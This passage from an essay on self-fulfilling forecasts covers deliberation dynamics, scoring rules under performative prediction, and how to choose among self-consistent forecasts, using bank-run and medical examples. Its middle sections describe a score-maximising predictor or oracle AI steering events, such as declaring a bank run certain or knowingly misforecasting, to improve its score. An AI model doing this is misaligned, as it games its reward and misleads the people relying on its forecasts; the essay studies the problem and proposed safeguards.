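| 1 | 0.662 | 3.38 | 6.62 | 4.48 |
| 2 | 0.598 | 4.02 | 5.98 | 4.81 |
| 3 | 0.565 | 4.35 | 5.65 | 4.92 |

The probability keeps falling towards 1/2, where both cities are worth 5 and he has no reason to lean either way.

With k = 1, he overshoots. His probability of going to Aleppo drops from 0.9 to 0.11, climbs back to 0.89, and keeps swinging between roughly those two values forever. Armendt notes that deliberation in this problem is sure to settle if the man adjusts continuously, but may oscillate if he adjusts in separate steps, unless he dampens them over time.

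Another of Skyrms's rules, the Darwin dynamic, multiplies each act's probability by the act's utility divided by that of the status quo. It takes the man from 0.9 to 0.9 × 1/1.8 = 0.5 in one round. The two rules reach the same equilibrium by different paths. Harper reports a general result of Skyrms's that explains why: if beliefs respond continuously, an equilibrium for one rule that seeks the good is an equilibrium for all such rules.

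### Trying out forecasts in thought

The forecaster's version is simpler because she has one provisional forecast p instead of probabilities for several acts. She calculates R(p), takes that as her next provisional forecast, and repeats. Nobody else hears the provisional forecasts, so they don't affect the bank. If the process stops at some number, that number is self-consistent.

Whether deliberation settles depends on the slope of R. Let p* be a self-consistent forecast and s the slope of R there, and suppose the provisional forecast is off by a small amount e. Then R(p* + e) is approximately p* + s × e, so each round multiplies the error by about s. If s is between −1 and 1, the error shrinks and p* is attracting. If s is above 1, the error grows. If s is below −1, the error grows and changes sign each round, so the forecasts overshoot p* by more and more.

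In the bank run, the slope is 0.4 at 0.1, about 1.23 at 0.6 and 0.64 at 0.9, so 0.1 and 0.9 are attracting and 0.6 is repelling. A forecaster who starts at 0.5 moves to 0.476, then 0.446, then 0.410, reaches 0.116 after ten rounds, and ends at 0.1. One who starts at 0.65 moves to 0.660, then 0.672, then 0.687, reaches 0.827 after ten rounds, and ends at 0.9.

The forecast 0.6 is the boundary between the two. If the forecaster starts from the baseline, as is natural, a baseline of 0.59 leads her to print "10%" and one of 0.61 leads her to print "90%". This small difference in the starting point determines whether a run on the bank is likely.

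In the bank rescue, full correction never settles. The forecaster moves her forecast from 0.3 to 1, because the bank would fail. She then moves it from 1 to 0, because the regulator would rescue the bank, and from 0 back to 1.

She could correct only a fraction c of the error each time, so that p becomes p + c(R(p) − p). If c is 0.1, she eventually alternates between about 0.474 and 0.526. A smaller c narrows the swing but doesn't end it, because R(p) is always at least 1/2 away from p. If she keeps reducing c as she goes, her forecast approaches 1/2, but 1/2 is not self-consistent either.

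Smaller corrections do help in the softened rescue, where the chance of a rescue rises steadily as the forecast goes from 0.49 to 0.51. The slope at 0.5 is −50, so full correction overshoots by a wide margin. Correcting only a fraction c of the error each time multiplies a small error by 1 − c(1 − s), where s is the slope. Here that is 1 − 51c, so the error shrinks if c is below about 0.039, and a forecaster who corrects 1% of the error each time will settle at 0.5. Partial correction can't make the bank run's 0.6 attracting, because the slope there is above 1 and the multiplier exceeds 1 for every positive c.

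Arntzenius (2008), in *No Regrets*, would say that the softened rescue is the only possible kind. He uses Brouwer's theorem to prove that deliberation always has an equilibrium if probabilities respond continuously. The proof fails if a predictor's response to the deliberator's final probabilities jumps. He dismisses such predictors because he thinks the laws of nature are very plausibly continuous, in which case no physical system could behave that way.

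This may be right about regulators too, but it doesn't help a newspaper much. The sharper the regulator's cutoff, the more precisely the newspaper must match the self-consistent forecast. If the regulator's whole change in response happened between forecasts of 0.499999 and 0.500001, a forecast correct to five decimal places could still be completely wrong about the bank.

### What to do when deliberation ends

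The man in Damascus, by contrast, can reach his equilibrium, but at that equilibrium he is undecided, and he still has to choose a city.

Joyce would let him pick either city, since the two are now tied. Arntzenius goes further and holds that an ideally rational person is *always* in equilibrium. For him, the story about step-by-step adjustment is only "a crutch" that helps us see that an equilibrium exists. He evaluates the probabilities people assign to their acts, not the acts themselves.

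Arntzenius admits that this is odd for a theory of decision. He still prefers it to the usual reading of a mixed decision, in which people decide to perform certain acts with certain probabilities. He argues that people hardly ever have a suitable chance device, and that if they did, they would face a different problem, with one option for each setting of the device.

Armendt's view that people should act on their present beliefs doesn't require an equilibrium. The three accounts differ little in practice, because all of them can endorse his advice to "just pick". He points out that just picking is also easier than finding the exact equilibrium when the payoffs are lopsided.

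Plommer objects that this only postpones the regret. Once the man finds himself riding to Aleppo, he will expect Death to have foreseen it and will wish he had stayed.

Plommer argues that Arntzenius's model miscalculates expected utilities. Suppose a predictor has put $100 in whichever of two boxes it foresaw the chooser would not take, and box A comes with an extra $10. The equilibrium probability of choosing A is 11/20, which makes each box worth $55. The model therefore values indecision at $55 as well. But if the predictor foresaw the final choice, and not just the odds, the chooser is certain to miss the $100. Choosing A with probability 11/20 is then worth only $5.50. Plommer tentatively prefers Joyce's account, which leads to the same final beliefs without treating them as a mixed decision.

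This seems to me a serious problem for anyone who hopes to use equilibrium to decide what the traveller should do. The forecaster doesn't face it, because her deliberation settles on a number, and printing that number is an act. If she settles on 0.1 in the bank run, she can print 0.1 and it will be true.

### How risk aversion moves the resting point

Whether equilibrium probabilities should govern the act matters most when those probabilities are uneven. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, discusses an example by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells. The chooser can take an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes that contain $100 between them. If a reliable predictor predicted that the chooser would take one of the boxes, the $100 is in the other. If it predicted that the chooser would take the envelope, each box contains $50.

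Whatever the chooser believes, at least one box has an expected value of $50 or more. So under causal decision theory her probability of taking the envelope falls to 0 as she deliberates, although people who take a box usually get nothing. Spencer and Wells think she should take the envelope.

Solomon shows that risk aversion can change the result. He uses a theory of Lara Buchak's that gives less weight to better outcomes, for instance by replacing the probability p of getting at least a certain amount with p². If the predictor is right 90% of the time, deliberation then ends with a probability of about 0.85 for the envelope and 0.07 for each box, where all three options are equally good. Solomon leaves open whether the chooser may then pick any option, in which case she has no reason to favour the envelope, or should choose with those probabilities, in which case she will usually take it.

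Risk aversion can also turn indecision into a decision. In Egan's example, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths, but he thinks that only a psychopath would press it. With Solomon's numbers, a risk-neutral Paul ends with about a 0.05 probability of pressing, while a risk-averse Paul ends certain that he won't. Risk aversion makes no difference in the symmetrical version of Death in Damascus, because both cities carry the same risk. It also doesn't affect the forecaster's procedure, since R(p) doesn't depend on her attitude to risk.

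### Why revise in this way?

In his blog post *Back to ratificationism?*, Schwarz says he likes Skyrms's picture but doubts the details. He asks why discovering that one option is better should make someone very slightly more confident that she will choose it. Skyrms's rationale is that she knows she maximises expected utility and that her present calculation is an estimate of her final one. This makes it reasonable for her to become more confident that she will choose the better option, but it doesn't settle by how much.

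It is also unclear how she should revise her other beliefs as the probabilities of her acts change. The natural proposal is Jeffrey's rule, which lets her change those probabilities while keeping fixed the probability of everything else given each act. Harper tests this on a two-player game in which both players use the Darwin dynamic and work through each other's calculations. Two successive rounds would fit Jeffrey's rule only if a conditional probability were 1.2, which is impossible. Skyrms himself left room to doubt whether any Bayesian approach fits information that comes from computation rather than observation.

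The forecaster's procedure is easier to defend because it is a way of searching for a solution to R(p) = p and doesn't depend on any claim about how beliefs ought to change. But then she has no special reason to search by repeated correction. If she solves the equation directly, she will find 0.6 as well as 0.1 and 0.9, and 0.6 will be just as accurate as the other two if she prints exactly that number.

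### When deliberation reconciles rival theories

Some philosophers hoped that deliberation would bring evidential and causal decision theory into agreement. Ellery Eells argued that whatever allows a predictor to foresee a choice must work through the chooser's beliefs and desires. Someone who fully knows her own beliefs and desires would therefore learn nothing more about the prediction from her choice. Skyrms's model alone doesn't produce this agreement. In Newcomb's problem, an evidential deliberator who starts undecided ends up in a state where she will probably take one box but has some chance of taking both.

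*Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan, 2023) explains how Simon Huttegger added a second process to the model. The chooser thinks the closed box is more likely to contain the million if she takes only that box than if she takes both. As she learns what she is inclined to choose, these two probabilities move closer together. The evidential theory favours taking just the closed box when the gap between them exceeds 0.001 ($1,000/$1,000,000). The gap eventually falls below that, so she takes both boxes wherever she began, as causal theorists recommend.

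Khan shows that this doesn't carry over to Death in Damascus. In her version, survival is worth 10, death is worth 0, and fleeing to Aleppo subtracts 1. Let x be the probability that Death is in Aleppo if the traveller stays, and y the probability that he is there if she flees. Staying is worth 10x and fleeing is worth 9 − 10y, so staying is better exactly when x + y exceeds 0.9. If x and y approach each other at the same rate, their sum never changes. An evidential deliberator then ends certain to stay if the sum starts above 0.9 and certain to flee if it starts below. A causal deliberator ends undecided, with a probability of fleeing a little under one half. The two deliberators agree only if x and y move in a less natural way and at exactly the right speed.

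Huttegger's process wouldn't help the newspaper in any case. It removes a correlation that comes from a common cause, but the printed forecast itself causes the regulator's reaction, and self-knowledge can't remove that effect.

### Arriving at the worse of two equilibria

Deliberation that starts with an open mind can still end badly. Harper describes a game in which the first player can take 0.6 for certain or play L or R. If she plays L or R, the second player chooses between L and R without knowing which she played, and he does better if he matches her. L gives her 1 if he matches it and 0 otherwise. With R, she gets 0.2 if he matches it and 0.8 otherwise.

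If both players start with equal probabilities for all their options, L and R are each worth 0.5 to her, so she moves towards the certain 0.6. The probabilities of L and R shrink together, which gives him no reason to favour either reply, and she settles for 0.6. Harper argues that rational players would do better. She would never give up 0.6 to play R, because if he expected R, he would match it and leave her with 0.2. So if she turns down the 0.6, he should infer that she played L, and she gets 1.

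In Schwarz's example with a single chooser, a black box and a white box each contain at least $1, and possibly much more, if the predictor foresaw that she would open one of them. She can also open neither and receive one cent, and if the predictor foresaw this, both boxes are empty. Being undecided between the boxes is one equilibrium and opening neither is another. If she starts out very confident that she will open neither, deliberation makes her certain of it, and she receives only the cent.

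Schwarz agrees that this is an implausible place to start, but says it is easy to construct cases where starting evenly also ends badly. He suggests an alternative he calls "look-and-leap", in which the agent counts states of indecision as options and goes straight to the best ratifiable one. Arntzenius likewise adds that an ideally rational person is always in an equilibrium that no other equilibrium beats. Both proposals avoid the bad results, but Schwarz acknowledges that the leap isn't driven by evidence, unlike the changes of belief in Skyrms's model.

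That drawback matters less to a forecaster who is only searching for a number. If she starts at 0.65 in the bank run and sees that she is heading for 0.9, she can go back and print 0.1 instead. But accuracy alone gives her no reason to do so, whereas the chooser with the boxes knows which equilibrium is better because she prefers dollars to cents.

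## What a predictor rewarded for accuracy will report

A forecaster who only wants to be right can publish any self-consistent forecast. If her pay depends on her score, she may earn more by publishing one that isn't self-consistent. Proper scoring rules reward honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect the event. If it does, she can also improve her score by making the event easier to predict.

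### Two ways to a better score

Suppose a predictor announces p, and the event then has probability R(p). Its expected squared penalty is

R(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − R(p))p² = (p − R(p))² + R(p)(1 − R(p)).

The first term on the right is the squared gap between the report and the true probability, which is zero for a self-consistent forecast. The second term is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the true probability. It is 1/4 when the event has probability 1/2 and zero when the outcome is certain. Weather forecasters can't change the second term, so they do best by closing the gap. A predictor that influences the event may leave a small gap if doing so makes the outcome more predictable.

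A forecast is *performatively optimal* if it has the best expected score once its own effect on the outcome is counted. Setting the derivative of the penalty to zero shows how large a gap such a forecast leaves. If it lies strictly between 0 and 1, and R is smooth there with slope R′(p), then

p − R(p) = R′(p) × (p − 1/2).

So the forecast is self-consistent only if R is flat at that point or the forecast happens to be exactly 1/2.

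If an audience reacts only mildly, with R(p) = 0.24 + 0.2p, the one self-consistent forecast is 0.3, which has a penalty of 0.21. Reporting about 0.233 instead makes the true probability about 0.287 and lowers the penalty to about 0.207. The predictor gains a little by understating the chance of the event, because the lower forecast makes the event less likely and so easier to predict.

### The best-scoring report on each bank

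For the bank run, the table splits the penalty into its two parts.

| Forecast p | True chance R(p) | Squared gap | Remaining uncertainty | Expected penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.081 | 0.007 | 0.074 | 0.081 |
| 0.03 | 0.082 | 0.003 | 0.075 | 0.078 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.003 | 0.051 | 0.054 |

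A newspaper's program that maximises its expected score will announce that a run is certain, because a forecast of 100% scores best. The announcement will give the run a 94.6% chance. The forecast is off by only about five points, so someone checking the program's record might see little wrong with it, but a forecast of 3% would have left the chance of a run at about 8%.

The program does this because the savers in this example are slightly more predictable when they panic. The squared penalty treats a certain run and a certain escape alike.

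The logarithmic rule, also standard, penalises a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to what actually happened. The penalty is infinite if that probability was zero, so the program will no longer report that a run is certain. Its best report is about 0.97, which makes the actual chance of a run about 94%, so the savers are hardly better off.

In the bank rescue, each forecast leads to a certain outcome, so the second term is always zero and the predictor can only try to reduce the gap. It therefore reports 1/2, knowing that the bank will then fail. No honest forecast exists, so the predictor isn't giving one up for a better score.

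Even when an honest forecast exists, another forecast may receive a smaller penalty. Suppose the regulator is more reluctant, and the chance of a rescue rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the forecast goes from 0.69 to 0.71. The self-consistent forecast is about 0.696, with a penalty of about 0.21. If the predictor reports 0.69 instead, no rescue comes, the bank fails for certain, and the penalty is 0.31², or about 0.10. By moving its forecast less than one percentage point, the predictor turns a 70% chance of failure into a certainty and roughly halves its penalty. If the chance of a rescue rose between 0.29 and 0.31 instead, the predictor would do best to report 0.31, and the regulator would save the bank.

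### How often the best report is wrong, and by how much

A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if, when reports don't influence the outcome, the true probability is the single best report. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every such rule, there is a reaction function with a slope below 1 and only one self-consistent forecast, where some other report scores better than that forecast.

The proof starts with R(p) = p, where every forecast is self-consistent. Some extreme forecast scores better than a given middling one because it makes the outcome more predictable. Tilting R very slightly leaves only the middling forecast self-consistent. A small enough tilt barely changes the scores, so the extreme forecast still scores better.

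If a smooth R is drawn at random from any of a broad class of distributions, the probability is zero that a performatively optimal report strictly between 0 and 1 is self-consistent. This is unsurprising, because the equation above would require R to be flat exactly where it crosses the diagonal, or to cross it exactly at 1/2. Forecasts of 0 and 1 can be both optimal and self-consistent. For example, if announcing that a bank will certainly fail is enough to make it certain to fail, the announcement is self-consistent and earns a perfect score.

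The more strongly people react to a report, the further the best report can be from the true probability. If the slope of R never exceeds L in absolute value, then under the squared penalty the best report is within L/2 of the true probability. With L = 0.1, the error is at most five percentage points.

If L is below 1, there is exactly one self-consistent forecast, and the best report lies within L/(2(1 − L)) of it. This second bound becomes useless as L approaches 1, and Oesterheld and colleagues show that no useful bound exists there. In one of their examples, R(p) is 0.024 + 0.97p for forecasts up to 0.8 and stays at 0.8 above that. The only self-consistent forecast is 0.8, with a penalty of 0.16. A report of 0 is as far below that forecast as possible, but it is nearly accurate because the event then has only a 2.4% chance, and its penalty is 0.024.

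In their simulations with two outcomes and straight-line reaction functions, the worst error reaches the L/2 bound for every slope up to 1/2. For instance, with a slope of 0.25 and a self-consistent forecast of 1/6, the highest-scoring report is 0, while the true probability is 12.5%. For steeper lines the worst error shrinks, because R comes close to the diagonal and almost any report is nearly true.

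They also generated 1,000 random linear reaction functions for forecasts over five outcomes, and found the best report for 948 of them within their time limit. The straight-line distance between the five reported probabilities and the five true ones averaged 0.10, and was above about 0.14 in a quarter of the cases. Real audiences don't react according to random linear functions, though, so we can't infer from these figures how far a real forecaster would stray.

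### Repairing the scoring rule

Since the size of the error depends on the scoring rule, one might look for a better rule. Every report gives the predictor a *stake* in the event, meaning the difference between its score if the event happens and its score if it doesn't. For smooth rules, the equation for the best report becomes

p − R(p) = R′(p) × stake / (rate at which the stake changes with p).

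Under the squared penalty, the stake is 2p − 1 and changes at a rate of 2, which gives the earlier equation. The error stays small only if the stake changes quickly compared with its size. An exponential stake, e^(Kp), does this everywhere because its rate of change is K times its size, so the error is at most L/K. A designer who knows L can make the error as small as she likes by choosing a large enough K.

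In the bank run the slope never exceeds 1.25, so K = 125 keeps the error within one percentage point. The best report is then about 0.913, and the true chance of a run is about 0.908. This is close to honest, but the predictor still has a large stake in a run and steers towards the highest self-consistent forecast. With the mirror-image rule, which gives it a stake in the bank's survival, it would report about 0.095. The scoring rule therefore determines which of these nearly honest forecasts the predictor gives, without taking the savers' interests into account.

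Such rules are also impractical. With K = 125, the penalty for misreporting by a given amount is about a billion times larger when the true probability is 2/3 than when it is 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that nobody would pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. A program trained on such a rule might learn to forecast well near 2/3 and badly near 1/2. They prove that every rule with a comparable guarantee has this defect, and that the defect grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. The guarantee also requires a limit on the slope, which the bank rescue lacks because of its sharp cutoff.

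With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule, even an impractical one, eliminates the error for a given L. When L is small, the remaining error is at least proportional to L.

Forecasts over two outcomes lie on a line, and the stakes can grow exponentially from one end to the other. With three outcomes, forecasts fill a triangle, and a small step in *any* direction would have to change the stakes by a large proportion, which can't happen everywhere in the triangle. Every forecast lies on a curve joining forecasts that would score equally well if they were true, so some of these curves have to cross the middle of the triangle. But a step along a curve has to change the stakes as sharply as a step across it, which forces the curve to bend tightly at every point. A curve that bends this tightly fits inside a small circle and can't cross the middle.

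### Training a predictor to ignore its own influence

A designer can keep the scoring rule and change how the predictor uses it. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that the predictor treat the true probability as fixed at the value its last forecast, p, produced, and choose the best report for that value. Under a strictly proper rule, the best report is that value, R(p). Repeating the procedure therefore amounts to the forecaster repeatedly correcting its forecast, which can stop only at a self-consistent forecast.

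In machine learning, one version of this is *repeated risk minimisation*, in which developers fit each new model to the outcomes that the previous one brought about. Another version, *repeated gradient descent*, moves the model only part of the way each time. Under the squared penalty, a predictor that exploits its influence adjusts its forecast using the full derivative, 2(p − R(p)) + R′(p)(1 − 2p). Gradient descent with the outcomes held fixed uses only the first term, 2(p − R(p)), and so ignores how the forecast affects the event.

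In the bank run, a program trained this way with small steps ends at 0.1 or 0.9, depending on where it starts, regardless of which would score better. Oesterheld and colleagues think this could be safer, especially for an *oracle AI*, a system built to answer questions and not to pursue goals of its own. An oracle that maximised its score would have a goal, since it would be choosing forecasts for their effects. But training that ignores those effects can still lead to a bank's collapse, for example if it happens to start at 0.65.

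Prediction markets can work in a similar way. Oesterheld and colleagues model a market in which each trader has little weight, and find that its equilibrium forecast is close to a self-consistent one. A small trader can hardly move the price, so she gains little by trying to use the price to change the event.

### Beliefs that affect their own truth

Epistemologists have argued about the same conflict in people's private beliefs. According to *accuracy-first epistemology*, a belief is good fundamentally because it is close to the truth, and the rules of rational belief are good means to that end. Its proponents often use the squared penalty to measure the inaccuracy of a *credence*, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. In 2013 Hilary Greaves challenged the programme with cases in which a credence affects what it is about. In *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* (2017), Konek and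 Levinstein retell three of these cases and defend the programme.

In Leap, Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his credence x that he will succeed. Every credence is therefore self-consistent. His expected penalty is x(1 − x), so he gets the best score by being certain that he will succeed or certain that he will fall.

In Promotion, Alice's boss dislikes confident people, so Alice's chance of promotion is 1 minus her credence that she will get it. A credence of 1/2 is the only self-consistent one, and it also has the lowest expected penalty. It is one of the exceptions the equation allows.

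The hardest case for the programme is Imps. Emily sees a child playing in front of her, while ten more children sit in a summerhouse and read her mind. If her credence that the first child is there is x, each of the ten will come out with chance 1 − 0.5x. If she is certain that the first child is there, each of the ten has a 1/2 chance of coming out, and her total expected penalty is 10 × 1/4 = 2.5. If she manages to be certain that the first child isn't there, all ten will come out. She can predict that perfectly, so her total penalty is only 1, for the one false belief. Greaves calls this an "epistemic bribe", and most people would say that Emily shouldn't take it.

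The size of the bribe depends on which beliefs we count. Joyce and Weatherson's *Accuracy and the Imps* defines the squared penalty as an average over a chosen set of propositions. Suppose the set contains every proposition Emily can build from the eleven basic ones with "and", "or" and "not". If she takes the bribe, she is certain of a scene that differs from the real one. Exactly half of these propositions have different truth values in the two scenes, so her average penalty is 1/2. If she refuses, she spreads her credence evenly over the 1,024 ways the other ten children might behave. Her average penalty is then just under 1/4, so by this measure taking the bribe makes her less accurate.

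A forecaster can't use this defence, because her employer scores only the questions on the list. If a program forecasts eleven banks and its forecast for one of them calms or frightens the customers of the other ten, the program may score higher overall by getting that one wrong. The same incentive can arise with a single question. Oesterheld and colleagues note that Greaves's examples of knowingly adopting a false belief involve several propositions, while their own results need only one.

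### Fitting the world and changing it

Konek and Levinstein answer Greaves by separating a state of belief from the act of adopting it. They borrow an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when butter is on his list, he made a mistake in his shopping. If the detective writes down butter when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the notes. We judge actions by how well they make the world match our desires, and beliefs by how well they match the world.

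Adopting a credence is an action, and someone who cares only about accuracy should adopt whichever credence leads to the most accuracy. Emily should therefore take the bribe. But Konek and Levinstein hold that rational belief depends on the state a person ends up in. She is irrational if, given her evidence, she ought to regard some other state as more accurate than her own. Emily can see the child, so if she is certain that no child is there, she ought to regard a different state as more accurate. By the same test, any credence is rational for Bob, but only 1/2 is rational for Alice.

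They compare this with choosing a present. You can make sure your partner gets what she wants by buying her socks and giving her a pill that makes her want socks. The present then matches her wishes perfectly, but only because you changed them. In much the same way, a program that announces that a bank run is certain changes what savers do to match its prediction.

Konek and Levinstein's test is close to ratifiability. Joyce advised the traveller to keep deliberating until he learns nothing new from his own inclinations. If Alice does the same with her credences, she can settle only at 1/2, where learning her own credence gives her no reason to change it. The test doesn't lead her there by itself. If her credence is 0.8, her chance of promotion is 0.2, so she ought to prefer a credence of 0.2, and if she adopts that, she ought to prefer 0.8. Konek and Levinstein accept that their theory identifies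 when people are in a bad state but doesn't strictly prescribe what to do about it.

Konek and Levinstein also discuss a version of Promotion that is nearly the same as the bank rescue. The boss is sure to promote Alice if her credence is below 1/2 and sure not to otherwise. Whatever she believes, she ought to prefer another belief, so she is always irrational. Konek and Levinstein accept this too, and argue that practical choices can be just as bad. They imagine two buttons that pay money into Betsy's account and can sense her preferences. If she prefers one button, it pays $50 and the other pays $100. If she has no preference, the first pays $10 and the second pays nothing. In every case, she fails to prefer the button that pays more. They blame this on the cruelty of the world, not on their account of rationality.

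This is a good account of what readers want from a forecast. They use the number as they would use the detective's notes, so a number chosen for its effects doesn't give them what they need. The account is less useful to the forecaster, because everyone agrees that publishing is an act, and she is responsible for its effects. In Leap, the test gives Bob no reason to prefer a credence of 1 to a credence of 0, since either would be perfectly accurate. But he has an obvious practical reason to prefer 1, because with that credence he gets across.

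## Choosing among several self-fulfilling forecasts

In the bank run, the newspaper can print 10%, 60% or 90% and be right each time. Once it has ruled out every other number, it needs something besides accuracy to choose among these three.

### The most predictable outcome

The newspaper could print whichever of the three forecasts has the best expected score. To do this, it needs to know the scoring rule but nothing about the savers' interests. Under the squared penalty, this method eliminates 0.6 but can't choose between 0.1 and 0.9, which both have an expected penalty of 0.09. They also tie under the logarithmic rule.

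The tie depends on these exact numbers. If the highest self-consistent forecast were 0.91 instead of 0.9, its penalty would be about 0.082, and the newspaper would have to make a run likely just to get a slightly better score.

In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes describe an AI system that could correctly give an event either an 80% chance or a 30% chance. A system that maximises its expected score will say 80%, because the expected penalty is 0.16 instead of 0.21. A system that reports what it believes has no reason to prefer either answer, so something else must determine which one it gives. They see some reason to expect training to produce this second kind of system, because choosing reports for their scores takes extra calculation, which doesn't improve the score if the forecasts in the training data never affected events.

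### The best outcome for the people affected

If the newspaper cares about the savers, the obvious choice is 10%. To apply this rule, it has to decide whose interests count and how much. An investor who has bet against the bank would prefer 90%. If the bank is hiding losses, calm this month might lead to larger losses for the savers next year, and the newspaper can't learn that from the reaction function.

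The best outcome may also be one that no self-consistent forecast can produce. In *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design*, Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues (2025) study a game in which people can pay to help prevent a disaster. Everyone in a group risks losing what they have unless enough members contribute. A predictor forecasts who will contribute, and people who fully trust it contribute only if, by its forecast, their group would fall exactly one contributor short without them.

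Suppose Ann, Bea and Cal form a group that needs two contributions to stay safe. The forecast "Ann and Bea will contribute and Cal won't" comes true, because Ann and Bea can each see that the group needs them and Cal can see that it doesn't need him. The forecast "nobody will contribute" also comes true, because a single contribution would achieve nothing. Both forecasts are perfectly accurate, but the group stays safe only under the first.

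Now suppose that Ann and Cal are neighbours of Bea but not of each other. Ann's group is Ann and Bea, Cal's is Cal and Bea, and Bea's is all three. Each group still needs two contributions, so everyone is safe only if all three contribute. But if Bea expects both neighbours to contribute, she won't, because her group is safe without her. The only self-consistent forecast is that nobody will contribute.

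A predictor could still save all three by forecasting that Ann and Bea will contribute and Cal won't. Each of them would then think that their own group needs them, so all three would contribute, and the forecast would be wrong about Cal.

Góis and colleagues find in their experiments that a predictor can learn to raise welfare while losing some accuracy. In their full model, people lose trust in forecasts that turn out wrong, which limits how much accuracy the predictor can trade for welfare. Góis and colleagues also say that deliberately publishing a wrong forecast is unethical. A newspaper that accepts this can use welfare only to choose among forecasts that would come true.

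### Accurate forecasts that do harm

In medicine, too, an accurate forecast can do harm. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a medical centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer of its end-stage cancer patients because of the side effects. It uses a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows, and decides to treat only the patients likely to live longest. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre stops treating the patients who would have benefited.

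Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60 of them survive for six months with or without treatment. Another 100 have fast-growing tumours, and 40 of them survive that long with treatment but only 20 without it. Under the new policy, 20 more patients die within six months. Yet the model appears to improve, because its score on a common test rises from 0.60 to 0.71. The score is how often the model gives a better outlook to a randomly chosen survivor than to a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half.

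Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its result on this test doesn't fall once doctors use it. This is weaker than self-consistency, because the model may rank patients correctly while getting their chances of survival wrong. But with the same numbers, two different forecasts can also both be self-consistent. Suppose the centre treats everyone whose predicted chance of survival is above 30%. A patient with a fast-growing tumour has a 40% chance with treatment and a 20% chance without it, so a forecast of 40% leads to treatment and is correct, while a forecast of 20% leads to no treatment and is also correct.

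The paper's evidence consists of proofs, simulations and this hypothetical case, not records of patients whom a model harmed. The simulations show that such harm doesn't require extreme treatment effects. The paper also proves that, in its setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for treatment decisions, because it has changed nothing.

King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, argue that people overlook mistakes of this kind because a prediction that comes true gives no sign of error. One of their examples is software that predicts where crime will occur. Police send extra patrols there and record more crime than they otherwise would have, which confirms the prediction.

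If the newspaper always printed 90%, a run would follow nine out of ten of these forecasts, and its record would be just as reassuring to its editors. To see anything to correct, they would have to ask what would have happened if they had printed 10%.

### Starting from the baseline

The newspaper could instead start from the baseline and keep correcting the number until it stops changing. It would end at 0.1 if the baseline is below 0.6 and at 0.9 if the baseline is above 0.6.

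This rule doesn't keep the newspaper's influence small. If the baseline is 0.55, the rule leads to a forecast of 0.1, which cuts the chance of a run by 45 percentage points. Printing 0.6 would have raised it by only five. The baseline is also hard to find out if the newspaper publishes a forecast every day. Góis and colleagues consider publishing a snapshot of how things stood before any forecast, but readers may mistake it for a forecast. If the newspaper updates the snapshot as people respond, the outcome will also depend on how many updates it makes before people act.

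Repeated correction can also lead to a bad outcome when a good one is available. For example, suppose ten people form a single group that needs five contributions, and a coin is tossed for each person to set the starting forecast of whether they will contribute. If exactly five people are forecast to contribute, the forecast comes true. Otherwise, repeated correction ends with the forecast that nobody will contribute. Only 252 of the 1,024 possible starting forecasts, about a quarter, have exactly five contributors. For 100 people who need fifty contributions, the share is about 8%. Góis and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for groups in which everyone's contribution affects everyone else.

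### What people already expect

Another rule is to print the self-consistent forecast closest to what savers already expect. The newspaper would need to survey them, because their expectations can differ from the baseline. For example, most savers may think a run is unlikely but still be ready to withdraw at the first sign of trouble.

This rule picks the candidate forecast closest to what savers expect on average. If they put the chance of a bank run at 20%, it gives 10%. The rule works badly when savers disagree. If half of them expect 10% and the other half expect 90%, the average is 50% and the rule picks 60%, which none of them expected. Savers may also get their expectations from yesterday's newspaper, in which case the rule repeats an earlier choice.

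People's expectations of one another also matter here. The economist Thomas Schelling called an option a *focal point* when people settle on it because each expects the others to. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, argues that prices in prediction markets can play this role. Traders in these markets buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, so people read the price as a probability. Many donors may privately doubt a candidate, and if they all see the candidate's price fall, each learns that others have doubts too. Nechepurenko expects the effect to be strongest when the price is public and credible, the change lasts, and there is no competing forecast.

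Nechepurenko applies this to the 2024 American presidential election. After the June debate, the price of a Trump victory on the prediction market Polymarket rose by about 11 cents on the dollar, but four hours later it was only 2 cents above where it started. After the assassination attempt in July, it rose by almost the same amount and stayed there. Nechepurenko predicts that the second rise influenced donors, journalists and party officials more than the first did.

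That prediction is still untested. The index behind it multiplies measures of how long a price change lasts, how much traders agree and how widely the trading is spread. The published values are rough estimates and assume the same spread of trading for every event. Nechepurenko also acknowledges that the data can't separate the effect of market prices from the effects of polls, news coverage and the debate itself. A price that makes victory look certain might even hurt a candidate by making supporters complacent.

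The paper's accuracy figures are another reason for caution. Polymarket, the most visible of three platforms, was right in 67% of its markets, while the much smaller PredictIt was right in 93%. The platforms differ in too many ways for us to tell why, but people evidently don't always coordinate around the best forecast.

This makes existing expectations a weak guide for the newspaper. If readers trust it enough, they will expect whatever it prints. If a rival prints 90% on the same morning, neither newspaper can predict the savers' reaction from its own forecast alone.

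### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

Game theorists have studied a similar problem, since many games have several *equilibria*, or combinations of choices in which no player can gain by changing only her own choice. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two ways of choosing among them in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988).

Suppose a bank has two savers, and each can leave her money in or withdraw it. The table gives one saver's payoffs, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

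| | The other saver stays | The other saver withdraws |
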